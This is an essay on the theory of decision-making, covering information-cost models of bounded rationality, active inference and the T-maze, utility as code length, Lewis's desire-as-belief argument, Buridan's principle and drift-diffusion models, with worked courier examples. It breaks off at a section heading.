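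Tishby and Polani tried this in a small maze where every step carried a penalty of 1 until the agent reached the target. With a low β, the agent moved almost at random and arrived slowly. As β rose, its routes became shorter and more definite. In the limit, it took only shortest routes. Among these it preferred the ones that needed less information, so the amount of information needed can rank options with equal reward.

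Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, wanted to isolate the cost to the agent. They dropped the term for the environment's response and included the agent's first decision, which information-to-go omits. They call the result Decision Information:

D(s) = E { log₂ [π(a | s) / p̂(a)] + D(s′) }

Here p̂(a) is the share of act a among the moves the agent makes on its way to the goal, averaged over starting points. An agent that behaves the same way everywhere has zero Decision Information.

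On a five-by-five grid, with moves up, down, left and right, the centre is four moves from each corner. When the penalty for using information was low enough for agents to take the shortest routes, they needed 5.42 bits to go from a corner to the centre but only 1.42 bits to go from the centre to a corner.

We can reproduce both figures by counting. If the goal is the bottom right corner, only "right" and "down" are useful, and each makes up half of the agent's moves. Four moves drawn at random in those proportions form a shortest route from the centre if two are "right" and two are "down". The probability of this is 6/16, and log₂(16/6) = 1.42. If the goal is the centre, the agent may have to approach from any side, so each of the four directions makes up a quarter of its moves. The probability of drawing a shortest route from a corner is then 6/256, and log₂(256/6) = 5.42.

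The walls make corners easier to reach. An agent that ignores its position and moves right or down at random can't overshoot the corner, because bumping into a wall only wastes a move. The same rule could easily take an agent past a goal in the centre. Starting from the centre, the agent reaches the corner in 5.5 moves on average instead of 4, so the 1.42 bits would save it 1.5 moves.

When Archer and colleagues penalised the use of information more heavily, agents increasingly moved in the same direction across large parts of the grid and used the edges as guides. On a larger grid, the corners became close to one another once the measure of distance included this penalty. This result depends on the small penalty for hitting a wall, and the corners would be further apart if that penalty were heavy. Similarly, a longer route along the river could be better for a courier than a short one with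 nine turnings, unless driving into the river were a serious risk.

However, the bit counts don't include the computation needed to find these policies. The algorithms that found the policies evaluated every square of the grid, which is the kind of exhaustive calculation that a limited agent can't carry out. Like the 20 bits that Harwood and colleagues calculated, these figures describe a policy rather than the processing inside the agent.

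### What the utilities hide

On the ranking question, the model is more specific than expected utility theory. It divides the strength of a preference into a part due to habit and a part due to value:

ln [p(long) / p(short)] = ln [p₀(long) / p₀(short)] + β · [U(long) − U(short)]

For Ana this is −0.51 + 1 = 0.49. Her habits favour the short road, but the difference in value outweighs them.

The model doesn't explain where the difference in value comes from. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) describes the utility function as "pre-defined" and external, in contrast to active inference, a theory that turns preferences into predictions. The problem was worse in an earlier version of the model, in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), where Ortega and Braun defined utility so that differences in it are proportional to differences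 in the logarithm of choice probability. If utility means only that, using it to explain Ana's choices is circular. The 2012 version can avoid this circularity because its utilities explain a departure from a prior, and we can use time pressure to measure that prior separately.

In *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, Ortega (2024) calls utilities and information costs interchangeable. The mathematics allows this, but Ana's dislike of traffic and her difficulty in changing a habit still seem to be different facts about her. Ortega also calls the tax unavoidable, but it is zero for Ben, who never departs from his prior.

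Prediction has a surprisingly small role in Grau-Moya and colleagues' model. They calculate the utility of an act by averaging over its possible outcomes, as in step 2 of the four-step claim. But the model penalizes only the information processing used to choose between acts once those averages are available, and puts no penalty on forecasting. The formula would also work if the utilities belonged directly to acts, as they do for the twitch-bot.

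Ortega and Braun do apply the same rule to predictions, but to represent caution. A negative β shifts an agent's forecast towards bad outcomes. The original short road has a 30 per cent risk of a jam and takes 19 minutes on average. If utility is minus the number of minutes and β = −0.06, the courier acts as if the risk were 72 per cent and values the road like a certain trip of 25.4 minutes. She therefore chooses the long road, which always takes 25. Two couriers with the same forecasts and utilities can thus choose differently because one trusts the forecasts less.

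The formula gives only a probability distribution over roads, and Ana must still commit to one. Ortega and colleagues write that acting optimally amounts to obtaining "just one random sample". Ana can't avoid the draw by always taking the most probable road, because that policy requires 1.20 nats and leaves her with 0.80. The search procedure gets closer to an act, since accepting a road ends the search. But when the short road comes to mind, a random number determines whether Ana accepts it. A computer gets that number from a random-number generator, and the theory doesn't specify what takes its place in a courier.

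## An agent whose preferences are predictions

Ortega and Braun's bounded chooser takes its utilities as given. Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, is meant to do without them. In this theory, an agent uses a model to predict what it will sense, and tries to keep the gap between prediction and sensation small. Burr (2017), in *Embodied Decisions and the Predictive Brain*, describes two ways to do this. The agent can revise the model to fit its senses, or it can hold the prediction fixed and act until its senses match it. For example, a courier who expects the depot door to be open and finds it shut can revise her belief or push the door open.

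In this theory, an agent's preferences are predictions that it holds fixed. A thirsty agent predicts that it will drink, and acts to make that prediction true. If this works, the ranking in step 3 requires only a comparison between two probability distributions, so information alone could determine the ranking.

### Why the agent checks the cue first

The agent scores each plan, or sequence of acts, by its expected free energy, and prefers plans with low scores:

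G = D(q(o) ‖ p(o)) + Σ q(s) · H[p(o | s)]

Here q(o) is the distribution of observations the agent predicts under the plan, p(o) is the distribution of observations it prefers, and q(s) is the distribution of states it predicts. The first term, called risk, is the relative entropy between predicted and preferred observations. The second term, called ambiguity, measures how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the state.

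The standard test is a T-shaped maze. *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II* (2023) uses a version in which the agent has two moves and four positions: the start, a cue, and a left and a right arm. One arm is much more likely than the other to give a reward, and a signal at the cue shows which. The agent sees the same kind of signal at the start, but there it is random. We can add the rule that the agent must stay in any arm it enters.

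Suppose the better arm gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other arm 20 per cent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Its preferred distribution gives a probability of 0.64 to a reward, 0.04 to no reward and 0.16 to each of the two signals. These are fairly strong preferences, since they put a reward at odds of 16 to 1 over no reward. (*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) treats odds of about 20 to 1 as strong.) In nats, the first moves score as follows:

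| First move | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 1.14 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| Enter an arm | 1.14 | 0.50 | 1.64 |
| Visit the cue | 1.14 | 0 | 1.14 |

All three moves carry the same risk because the good and bad outcomes in an arm happen to balance, so the moves differ only in ambiguity. The agent goes to the cue, where the signal depends entirely on which arm is better.

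An equivalent formula, which *EcoNet* (2025) gives alongside the first in a study of household energy use, makes the agent's curiosity explicit:

G = −I(s; o) − Σ q(o) · ln p(o)

The first term is now the mutual information between state and observation, which is how much the agent expects to learn about the state. The cue provides 0.69 nats, or one bit. An arm provides 0.19 nats, because a reward there is some evidence about which arm is better. Staying at the start provides nothing.

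In the simplified maze in *Active Inference* (2026), one arm contains cheese and the other a shock. An agent that plans only one step ahead still goes to the cue, because the cue provides one bit of information about which arm has which. But finding the cheese or the shock provides the same bit, so the choice between the cue and an arm depends on the agent's preferences, such as a strong aversion to shocks. If the reward were unreliable, visiting an arm would provide less information than the cue.

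### Plans that can't react

The second move reveals a weakness in the standard method. After seeing the signal, the agent can go to the better arm, which scores 1.00, for a total of 2.14. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that standard expected free energy scores fixed sequences of acts, so it can't represent a choice that depends on what the agent sees later. The fixed plan "cue, then left" scores 2.78, because left may turn out to be the worse arm. "Cue, then cue again" scores 2.28, because the calculation counts the same information twice. The agent still behaves sensibly in this maze, because both plans start at the cue and it can plan again after seeing the signal.

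Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, tested several methods in a similar maze. With all three methods that assigned value to information, the agent visited the cue in all 200 trials and always reached the reward. With two methods that did not, it never visited the cue and succeeded in 48 and 52 per cent of trials. In a second maze, where moves could go wrong, an agent using the standard method visited the cue in only 66 per cent of trials and succeeded in 61 per cent. With a version that let later actions depend on where earlier moves had taken the agent, it succeeded in every trial. In a third task, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, and it succeeded in 89 per cent of trials whether or not the method assigned value to information. The key and door came into view as the agent moved around, so it did not have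 to go anywhere just to learn.

These results show that the information term works, but not that an agent needs it to visit a cue. An ordinary planner that maximises only reward would also go there first if it looked two moves ahead and let its second move depend on the signal. With ln p(o) as its utility, visiting the cue and then the better arm scores −2.83, while going straight to an arm and staying there scores −3.67. The methods that failed in the first maze couldn't account for how the signal would be used in later moves.

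Curiosity also doesn't follow from treating preferences as predictions. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, cite Millidge and colleagues' finding that simply extending the free energy used in perception into the future does not make an agent explore. Nuijten and colleagues make an agent explore by adding "epistemic priors", distributions that favour informative plans. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) instead recasts expected free energy as a standard free energy with an added constraint. Both approaches put planning and perception in the same mathematical form, but someone still has to choose the addition that makes the agent curious.

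### What information is worth

The main difference between the two kinds of agent is how they treat useless information. The courier with the 30-minute deadline had no use for the 0.46 bits of information in the traffic bulletin. An agent that minimised expected free energy would listen to the bulletin anyway, provided that the penalty for listening was less than 0.32 nats, which is the same amount of information in the formula's units.

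Cooper and Velasquez show that when an agent can give up some reward to make observations before its final act, minimising expected free energy gives the same choices as maximising reward plus expected information gain, with a weight of exactly 1 on the information. In their simulations, an agent that chose this way usually did at least as well as planners that looked equally far ahead but valued only reward. On one large grid, it succeeded in 66.5 per cent of trials, against 2.5 per cent for a reward-only planner. But in a test where a wrong answer lost only as much reward as a right one gained, the agent gathered too much information, and a weight of 0.5 would have gained it more reward.

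They describe the weight of 1 as derived rather than tuned, because reward and information are both in nats. This seems only partly right, because someone still has to decide how many nats a reward is worth. Doubling all the rewards and penalties doesn't change the choices of a planner that maximizes only reward, but for a planner whose objective also includes information, it halves the weight of information relative to reward. In the test with too much exploration, doubling the rewards and penalties would have had the same effect as changing the weight to 0.5.

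The information term can also have no effect on which plan an agent chooses. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) examines a common class of models with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise. In these models, every plan has the same expected information gain unless some states are harder to observe than others. An agent whose sensors work equally well in every state therefore ranks its plans by preference alone.

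### Utility as code length

Preferences can take the form of probabilities, and the proof is short and needs no theory of the brain. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), a LessWrong post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives the proof. It uses the fact that an efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes, so that an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

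Suppose a parcel can arrive on time, arrive late or get lost, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Raising 2 to the power of each utility gives 4, 2 and 1, and dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The corresponding code lengths are 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits. Each length is 2.81 minus the utility, so the plan with the highest expected utility always has the shortest average code length.

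The same steps work for any utility function over a finite set of outcomes. For any positive number α, define

p(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^(αu(x))

Then −log₂ p(x) = log₂ Z − αu(x). Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome and α is positive, minimising the average code length means maximising expected utility. A commenter asked about unbounded utilities, such as that of an agent that always wants more paperclips, where no outcome could have the shortest code. Wentworth replied that we can treat such cases as limits of finite ones and measure each outcome's code length relative to a reference point.

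The average code length is the cross-entropy that the post on causal mirrors used, so it combines the entropy of a plan's result with its relative entropy from the target. Three roads show why this matters:

| Road | On time, late, lost | Expected utility | Average bits | Entropy | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| River road | 70%, 10%, 20% | 1.5 | 1.31 | 1.16 | 0.15 |
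| Hill road | 40%, 60%, 0% | 1.4 | 1.41 | 0.97 | 0.44 |

The motorway has the highest expected utility and the shortest description. But the river road, where one parcel in five gets lost, brings the world closest to the target distribution. Maximising utility and matching the target distribution are equivalent when all the plans have equal entropy, and Wentworth shows how to add variables to a problem to make the entropies equal. Without that adjustment, the best road can differ between the two criteria.

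This creates a problem for active inference. Nuijten and colleagues define risk over states instead of observations. If the agent can see the state directly and already knows how the world works, ambiguity and novelty (a further term for learning about the model) are zero, and expected free energy equals the relative entropy in the last column. An agent with this target would choose the river road over a motorway that never fails. In the second formula, the river road is attractive because its result is uncertain, so the agent learns something by seeing what happened to the parcel.

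A defender could reply that the target is too soft. If α is 5 instead of 1, the target gives on-time delivery a probability of 0.97, and the agent chooses the motorway by a wide margin. Any α above about 2.3 is enough for it to choose the motorway. But a utility maximiser makes the same choices for every α, so its utility function doesn't determine which α is right. An agent that minimises expected free energy therefore needs a fact about its preferences that expected utility theory leaves open.

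### Where the target distribution comes from

Wentworth's proof shows that we can write any such utility function as a distribution. It can't explain why the agent has that distribution, because the construction starts with the utilities. It also supports only the as-if reading of the four-step claim. In a comment, Wentworth explains that neither distribution has to be inside the agent, and that there may be no distinct optimiser. One distribution is an observer's model of how the world will turn out, and the other describes what the world is being pushed towards.

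Active inference places the target inside the agent, but Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) write in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that how to specify it has had "hardly any attention". They compared four ways to specify the target for an agent crossing a grid, using a hard or soft goal, with or without intermediate goals. Agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how the grid worked. The researchers supplied the target in all four cases.

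*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) gives another reason to distinguish preferences from predictions. In its simulations of an agent with bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, changing the agent's preferences changed which outcomes it sought, while changing the precision of its senses changed the evidence it received and how it used that evidence. Preferences also affected learning indirectly. They never entered the learning rule, but an agent committed to relieving one need experienced a narrower range of bodily states and so learned less about its other needs.

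### The dark room

An agent that only wants its predictions to come true could find a dark, silent room and stay there, predicting darkness and silence. Animals don't do this, an objection to predictive theories of the mind known as the dark room problem. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that how surprising a room is depends on the agent's model. A creature whose model predicts that it will eat, move around and explore would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising.

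Another reply is that expected free energy favours actions that teach the agent something, and a dark room offers nothing to learn. If we add a dark room to the T-maze and the agent gives equal preference to all five possible observations (reward, no reward, the two signals and darkness), the dark room scores 1.61 and the cue scores 0.92, so the agent leaves the room. But once it has seen the signal and knows how the maze works, every move scores 1.61. Curiosity therefore gets the agent out of the dark room only while it has something left to learn. After that, the agent has a reason to leave only if its target distribution favours some observations over others.

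Colin Klein argued in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that the dark room problem is serious. In his view, the solutions that rely on actual predictive mechanisms either fit the evidence badly or require intractable computations. Friston's general principle may avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that isn't literally true of organisms. Klein allowed that real creatures could be motivated in many ways consistent with the principle.

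A castaway in a lifeboat without food wants to eat but doesn't expect to. If her hunger were an ordinary prediction, the lack of food should have corrected it days ago. Active inference avoids the contradiction by using two distributions. Her forecast, q, assigns a high probability to going hungry, and her target, p, assigns a high probability to eating. But this concedes much of what Klein asks for in his title. If evidence changes q and leaves p alone, expecting food still differs from wanting it, even if both are called predictions.

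Burr considers a similar worry, that without an explicit measure of value the theory can't explain why an agent prefers one behaviour to another. One of his answers draws on evidence that the brain has several kinds of prediction error. Some signal only that an event was surprising, while others signal whether it was better or worse than expected. Comparing these errors could give the brain an implicit ranking without a separate calculation of value. Brains may work this way, but an error that signals whether an event was better or worse than expected already contains an evaluation.

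### Distant goals

A target distribution also has to guide particular acts. Burr discusses an objection by Basso, who argues that a distant goal usually does not specify the steps that lead to it. Someone who wants to go for a run has to put on trainers, fill a water bottle and lock the door. They might do each of these for other reasons, and in a different order. Predicting "I will have gone for a run" does not determine which step comes next.

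Burr answers that the body and the world supply much of what the goal leaves out. He draws on neuroscientist Paul Cisek's theory that the brain prepares several actions at once. Each action inhibits the others, while signals about rules, rewards and needs strengthen some, until one suppresses the rest. In one experiment, monkeys saw two possible targets for a reach. While they waited to learn which was correct, activity in a brain region that prepares movement represented both directions. Once they knew, activity for the correct direction grew stronger and activity for the other faded.

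Effort also narrows the options. People who can earn the same reward with either of two reaches tend to make the easier one, and they estimate the effort quickly and accurately. Starting an action can also make it harder to switch. A lion already chasing one gazelle, for example, would lose ground by turning to another. Lepora and Pezzulo built a model in which the movement under way feeds back into the decision, and it was faster and more accurate than two models without that feedback. Burr therefore treats a decision as extending over time, from the first thought of a run to the running itself. He also suggests that the brain gives more weight to the prediction errors it expects to be reliable, which would help it switch between deliberation and habit.

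This is a good answer for reaching and chasing, and it partly answers the commitment question, because mutual inhibition both selects an act and suppresses the competing ones. It is less convincing for the kinds of choice Basso had in mind. Burr acknowledges that buying a house requires someone to maintain a goal for months, and he says that one proposal for how simulated actions might help is speculative. A buyer can't use the effort of reaching to choose between houses. When effort does decide a choice, it is because the agent prefers less of it, and where that preference comes from also needs to be explained.

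### Can a belief do the work of a desire?

These objections draw on the Humean view of motivation, named after David Hume, that belief alone never moves an agent. A courier who believes that the short road is quicker has no reason to take it unless she also wants to arrive sooner.

Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between the two states with a shopping list. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine instead, the shopper should change the basket and the detective should change his list. In active inference, q works like the detective's list and p like the shopper's. The theory writes both in the same notation, as *On Goal-Models* proposed for goals and world-models, but uses them differently. It is therefore closer to the Humean view than the phrase "preferences are predictions"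 suggests.

A more radical view is that desires are beliefs about what would be good. David Lewis argued against a precise version of it in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and returned to it in 1996. For any proposition A, let A° be the proposition that A would be good. The view he attacked is that the strength of a rational agent's desire for A, V(A), on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the probability the agent gives to A°. He combined it with two standard assumptions:

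- V(A) is the average value of the different ways in which A could be true, weighted by how probable each is if A is true (this is Jeffrey's theory);
- when the agent learns something, it discards the cases this rules out and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, without changing how much it values any fully described case.

A small example shows the conflict. Let A be "the parcel arrives today". The agent starts with four equally probable cases and then learns that at least one of A and A° is true.

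| Parcel arrives today (A) | That would be good (A°) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | No | 1/4 | 0 |

1. Before the news, A° has a probability of 1/2, so V(A) is 1/2.
2. The news rules out the last case, which raises the probability of A° to 2/3. If desire is belief, V(A) must rise to 2/3 as well.
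3. But V(A) depends only on the cases in which the parcel arrives. The news rules out neither of them and leaves them equally probable, so V(A) must still be 1/2.

The agent can't satisfy both requirements. The same conflict arises whenever A and A° each have some chance of being true and the agent also gives some probability to both being false.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to avoid the conflict. Huw Price suggested in 1989 that the desire for A should equal the probability of A° *given A*. In the example, this is 1/2 both before and after the news, so the conflict disappears. The repair is natural because what matters is how good the parcel's arrival would be if it happened. But a Humean could describe the repaired agent as having one fixed desire, to be in a good case, and beliefs about how likely that is given A.

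Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek argued in 1997 that a critic of Hume could replace Jeffrey's theory with a version of causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about. They added that the result might apply only to ideally rational agents. Hájek and Philip Pettit later proposed that the meaning of "A would be good" might shift with the agent's state of mind. A° would then be a different proposition before and after the news, so the two probabilities would not have to match.

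Lewis's result shows that desires and beliefs can respond differently to the same evidence, even when they start out equally strong. It doesn't directly refute active inference, because p(o) is not the probability that an observation would be good. Active inference gets a similar separation by holding p fixed while q changes.

### Goals that decide what counts as a state

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that an agent's goal helps determine which states it distinguishes in the first place. In the accounts discussed so far, the agent starts with a model of the world, and its preferences rank what the model predicts. The paper takes inspiration from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. For example, someone who wants a drink of water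 sees several quite different objects as cups.

In the theory of telic states, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences. A telic state is a class of distributions that the goal treats as equally good. For example, someone walking to a park may not care which route they take, so all the routes belong to one telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, the same routes form two telic states, one for those that pass their favourite café and one for those that don't.

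Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, reaches a related conclusion using the example of Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes she should separate meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead her to a different meal than "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz argues that some of the values Masha has disavowed survive in how she divides up the possibilities. She limits the argument to agents such as humans, who can't consider every possibility in full detail. In Jeffrey's theory, which describes an ideal agent, dividing the possibilities more finely never changes how desirable an act is.

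The two couriers show how this could affect the four steps. The courier with the deadline only needs to distinguish arriving within 30 minutes from arriving later, so his model might contain just those two states. Suppose the firm drops the deadline and starts paying for speed, which makes the short road better. His model doesn't represent travel time in minutes, so the long road, which always met the deadline, still looks better on any utility function that favours arriving within 30 minutes. His old preference still affects his choice through his predictions, although he no longer has it.

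The van's look-ahead program could adapt to a new payment because its map already included the station. The courier's new payment depends on a distinction that his map doesn't include, and recalculating won't add it.

Amir and colleagues' own theory suggests that prediction can still come before preference, at a finer level. They assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which it uses to work out how likely different experiences are under each policy. The agent has to predict which routes pass the café before it can group them. The theory also takes the basic actions and observations as given, so the goal determines only how the agent sorts experiences.

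Whether the courier's predictions or preferences come first depends on the period we consider. On any one morning, he predicts and then ranks, as the four-step claim says. But his earlier preferences determined what he noticed and remembered on previous trips, and so which predictions he can make today. If he had also kept a record of his travel times, he could use it to work out how many minutes each road takes and change roads at once.

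## What makes one of two equally good options win

A courier choosing between two roads with the same average travel time still takes one of them. The traditional example of such a tie is Buridan's ass, a hungry animal that stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. It is named after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, although Nicholas Rescher argued in 1960 that the attribution is wrong.

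Buridan's ass, standing between two equally good bales of hay, can predict both meals perfectly and compare them correctly. Further prediction would not make one bale better than the other, so the example separates the question of how the ass commits to a bale from how it predicts and compares them.

### How continuity can starve an ass

In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) turned the story of Buridan's ass into a mathematical argument. He places one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1, and defines A_t(x) as the ass's position at time t if it starts at x.

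1. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1 at all times.
2. The ass is a physical mechanism, so its position at time t depends continuously on its starting point. A small enough change in the start makes as small a change as we like in the later position.
3. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between. For any time t, some starting points therefore leave the ass between the bales.
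4. By continuity again, these starting points fill a whole range. This holds even if t is long enough for the ass to starve.

The proof doesn't establish how wide the range is. Suppose the bales are two metres apart, and the ass's distance from the midpoint doubles every minute. If it starts 50 centimetres from the midpoint, it reaches a bale in one minute. From one millimetre it takes ten minutes, and from a thousandth of a millimetre it takes twenty. If we put the ass down at random, the chance that it is still walking is about one in a thousand after ten minutes and one in a million after twenty. Real asses don't starve this way because the fatal range is far too narrow to hit.

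Lamport's general principle is that no mechanism is guaranteed to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on a continuous input. The principle therefore applies to near ties as well as exact ones, and it matters more when deadlines are short. For example, a driver at a railway crossing without a barrier has to decide whether to cross or wait before the train comes. Drivers who arrive early enough cross, and drivers who arrive after the train has reached the crossing wait. If the car's position when the train comes depends continuously on when the car arrived, some arrival time in between leaves it on the track. Lamport imagines the driver starting to cross, hesitating, and switching between the brake and the accelerator. He thinks such indecision might cause real accidents, but says nobody knows whether it does.

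### Tie-breaking rules and noise

Giving the ass a rule, such as "go right if you are within a centimetre of the middle", moves the point of indecision without removing it. The ass then has to decide whether it is within a centimetre of the middle, and it can get stuck on that question if it stands almost exactly one centimetre to the left.

In his notes on the history of *Buridan’s Principle*, Lamport describes a newspaper article with a similar flaw. It proposed settling very close elections by tossing a coin, to avoid legal disputes over the exact count. The parties could then go to court over whether the count was close enough for a coin toss. (Lamport adds that counting votes is not exactly an instance of his principle.)

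Random disturbances don't guarantee that the ass will choose, even though small vibrations can topple a ball balanced on a knife edge. Lamport accepts that vibrations would stop anyone from starving an ass on purpose, but argues that if the ball lands on the edge at random, they are as likely to keep it there as to knock it off. Disturbances therefore change which starting points are fatal without eliminating them all.

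Giving up one of the conditions does work. A driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road can stop before deciding which side to pass, which removes the time limit. Someone who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each, which removes the need for a discrete choice. Deciding in advance always to wait at railway crossings would also work, but drivers won't wait an hour for a train.

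The principle depends on continuity, which is less certain in quantum mechanics, where a measurement can have discrete results. Lamport had no general argument for that case, but he analysed one device that reads a signal from the spin of an electron. He concluded that the electron could pass between its two detectors without hitting either.

### Arbiters and the value of waiting

Computer engineers met the problem in practice. Before each instruction, a computer checks whether an outside device has signalled for attention. If 0 volts means no and 5 volts means yes, the computer may read 2.5 volts if it checks while the signal is changing. Some of its circuits could then treat the signal as a yes and others as a no. An arbiter is a circuit that has to settle on one or the other.

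It makes little difference whether the computer responds to the device now or one instruction later, so the only serious error the arbiter can make is failing to choose in time. The arbiter therefore illustrates the commitment question even more clearly than Buridan's ass does.

Engineers deal with the problem by waiting. In a well-designed circuit, the chance of remaining undecided falls exponentially with time. If half of the undecided cases settle in each nanosecond, about one in a thousand remains after ten nanoseconds and one in a billion after thirty. Deciding whether to respond after the third instruction from now, instead of after the next one, gives the computer enough time to make failures rarer than other faults. But a test circuit that searches for the point of indecision can still make an arbiter hang for milliseconds when it normally takes a microsecond. James Anderson and Mohamed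 Gouda showed in 1991, without assuming continuity, that such failures are possible in computer circuits.

If brains are also continuous mechanisms, people can't be certain of deciding within any given time either. Someone who sees two ways to save a drowning child, and is still undecided when it is too late, has failed to act without choosing not to. That may morally excuse some omissions, though it would be harder to excuse an action this way. It may also affect how we judge weakness of will, since a person who thinks she should leave a party but hasn't left yet may be slow to commit rather than irrational. But we can't infer from the principle how often people get stuck, so it gives little support to this excuse in a particular case.

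### Picking a tin of soup

Shoppers facing a row of identical soup tins rarely get stuck. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used such cases to distinguish choosing, which is deciding for reasons, from picking, which people do when they are strictly indifferent between the options. In a later account of "small" decisions, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of being allowed only one sweet from a bowl of apparently identical ones, when you would rather have one than none.

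Someone choosing among equally good sweets has a reason to take one, but no reason to take a particular one. They don't need such a reason to act rationally, because they prefer any of the sweets to none. Similarly, Buridan's ass, standing between two equally good bales of hay, would be irrational if it starved, since it prefers either bale to hunger.

Picking also covers some cases in which the outcomes differ. If a prize is behind one of two closed doors and you have no idea which, the doors are equally good to you when you decide, although only one has the prize behind it. You might also pick a hotel without comparing them all, because the comparison would take more time than a better room is worth.

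However, this distinction concerns reasons, and answering the commitment question also requires a cause. Something must make the shopper's hand go to one tin rather than the one next to it, even if it gives her no reason to prefer that tin.

### Adding up evidence until it reaches a bound

One widely used model of decisions explains how one of two equally good options wins. Suppose a courier choosing between two roads recalls past trips one at a time. Each recollection gives one road a point, and she chooses a road once it is three points ahead. If the recollections favour the two roads equally often, each road wins half the time, and she needs nine recollections on average. If 60 per cent favour the shorter road, it wins 77 per cent of the time, after an average of about eight recollections.

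Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, list three assumptions that models of this kind usually share. Evidence for each option adds up over time, random fluctuations affect the total, and the decision comes when the evidence for one option is far enough ahead. The continuous version, called the drift-diffusion model, describes how the total x changes over a short time dt:

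dx = μ dt + σ dW

Here μ is the average rate at which evidence favours one option (the drift), σ is the strength of the noise, and dW is a random fluctuation. The total starts at 0. If it reaches a, the favoured option wins, and if it reaches −a, the other one does.

*A martingale analysis of first passage times of time-dependent Wiener diffusion models* (2015) uses a short method to find the chances and times. The idea is to look for quantities whose average stays the same until the decision ends. One of them is exp(−2μx/σ²), which equals 1 at the start. If P is the chance that the favoured option wins, then

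P · exp(−2μa/σ²) + (1 − P) · exp(2μa/σ²) = 1

and solving for P gives

P = 1 / [1 + exp(−2μa/σ²)]

The average of x − μt also stays the same, at 0. When the decision ends, the average of x is aP − a(1 − P), so the mean time is that amount divided by μ:

mean time = (a/μ) · tanh(μa/σ²)

When the bound a is 1, the noise σ is 1 and the drift μ is 0.5, the favoured option wins with probability 0.73 after a mean time of 0.92. Moving the bounds out to 2 raises the probability to 0.88 but more than triples the mean time, to 3.05. When the options are equally good, the drift is zero and each wins half the time. The mean time is then a²/σ², which is 1 when a and σ are both 1.

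The model can also represent a habit as a head start, with the total starting closer to one bound. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives the formulas for this case. With no drift and bounds at 1 and −1, a total that starts at 0.5 reaches the nearer bound first 75 per cent of the time, and the mean time to reach either bound is 0.75.

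The bounded chooser, deciding between two roads, also had a 0.73 probability of choosing the better one when it was worth 1 more and β was 1. The two formulas agree whenever β times the difference in utility equals 2μa/σ². Ortega and Braun's theory required a random draw but did not specify what would produce it in a courier, whereas in the drift-diffusion model noise in the evidence produces it.

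### A finite average without a time limit

The mean time of 1 for a perfect tie doesn't contradict Lamport, though it may seem to at first. Comparing the model with and without noise helps to explain why. Both bounds are one unit from the starting point, and σ is 1 in the noisy version.

| Drift | Time without noise | Mean time with noise | Chance that the favoured option wins, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
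| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0 | never ends | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Without noise, the decision time grows without limit as the options become more equal, as it does for Buridan's ass. Noise keeps the mean time from exceeding 1, because the fluctuations soon carry the total to one bound or the other, but it also makes the worse option win sometimes.

But a decision can take much longer than average. In a tie, about one decision in 375 is still going after five times the mean, and about one in 180,000 after ten times the mean. As in an arbiter, the chance of remaining undecided falls exponentially with time but never reaches zero, because some sequences of fluctuations will keep the total between the bounds past any deadline. Lamport's principle is about those sequences, while the formula averages over all of them.

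In his notes, Lamport describes a psychologist whose formula gave an infinite decision time for equal options, but who drew a finite curve through the data. This annoyed Lamport, but the curve could be right for average times even though no single decision has a guaranteed limit.

When the evidence favours neither option, a second bound, for the rival option, also makes decisions shorter on average than waiting for enough evidence in favour of a single act. Srivastava and colleagues point out that with no drift and only one bound, the mean decision time doesn't exist, because the total can move away from that bound for too long.

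### Two totals that hold each other back

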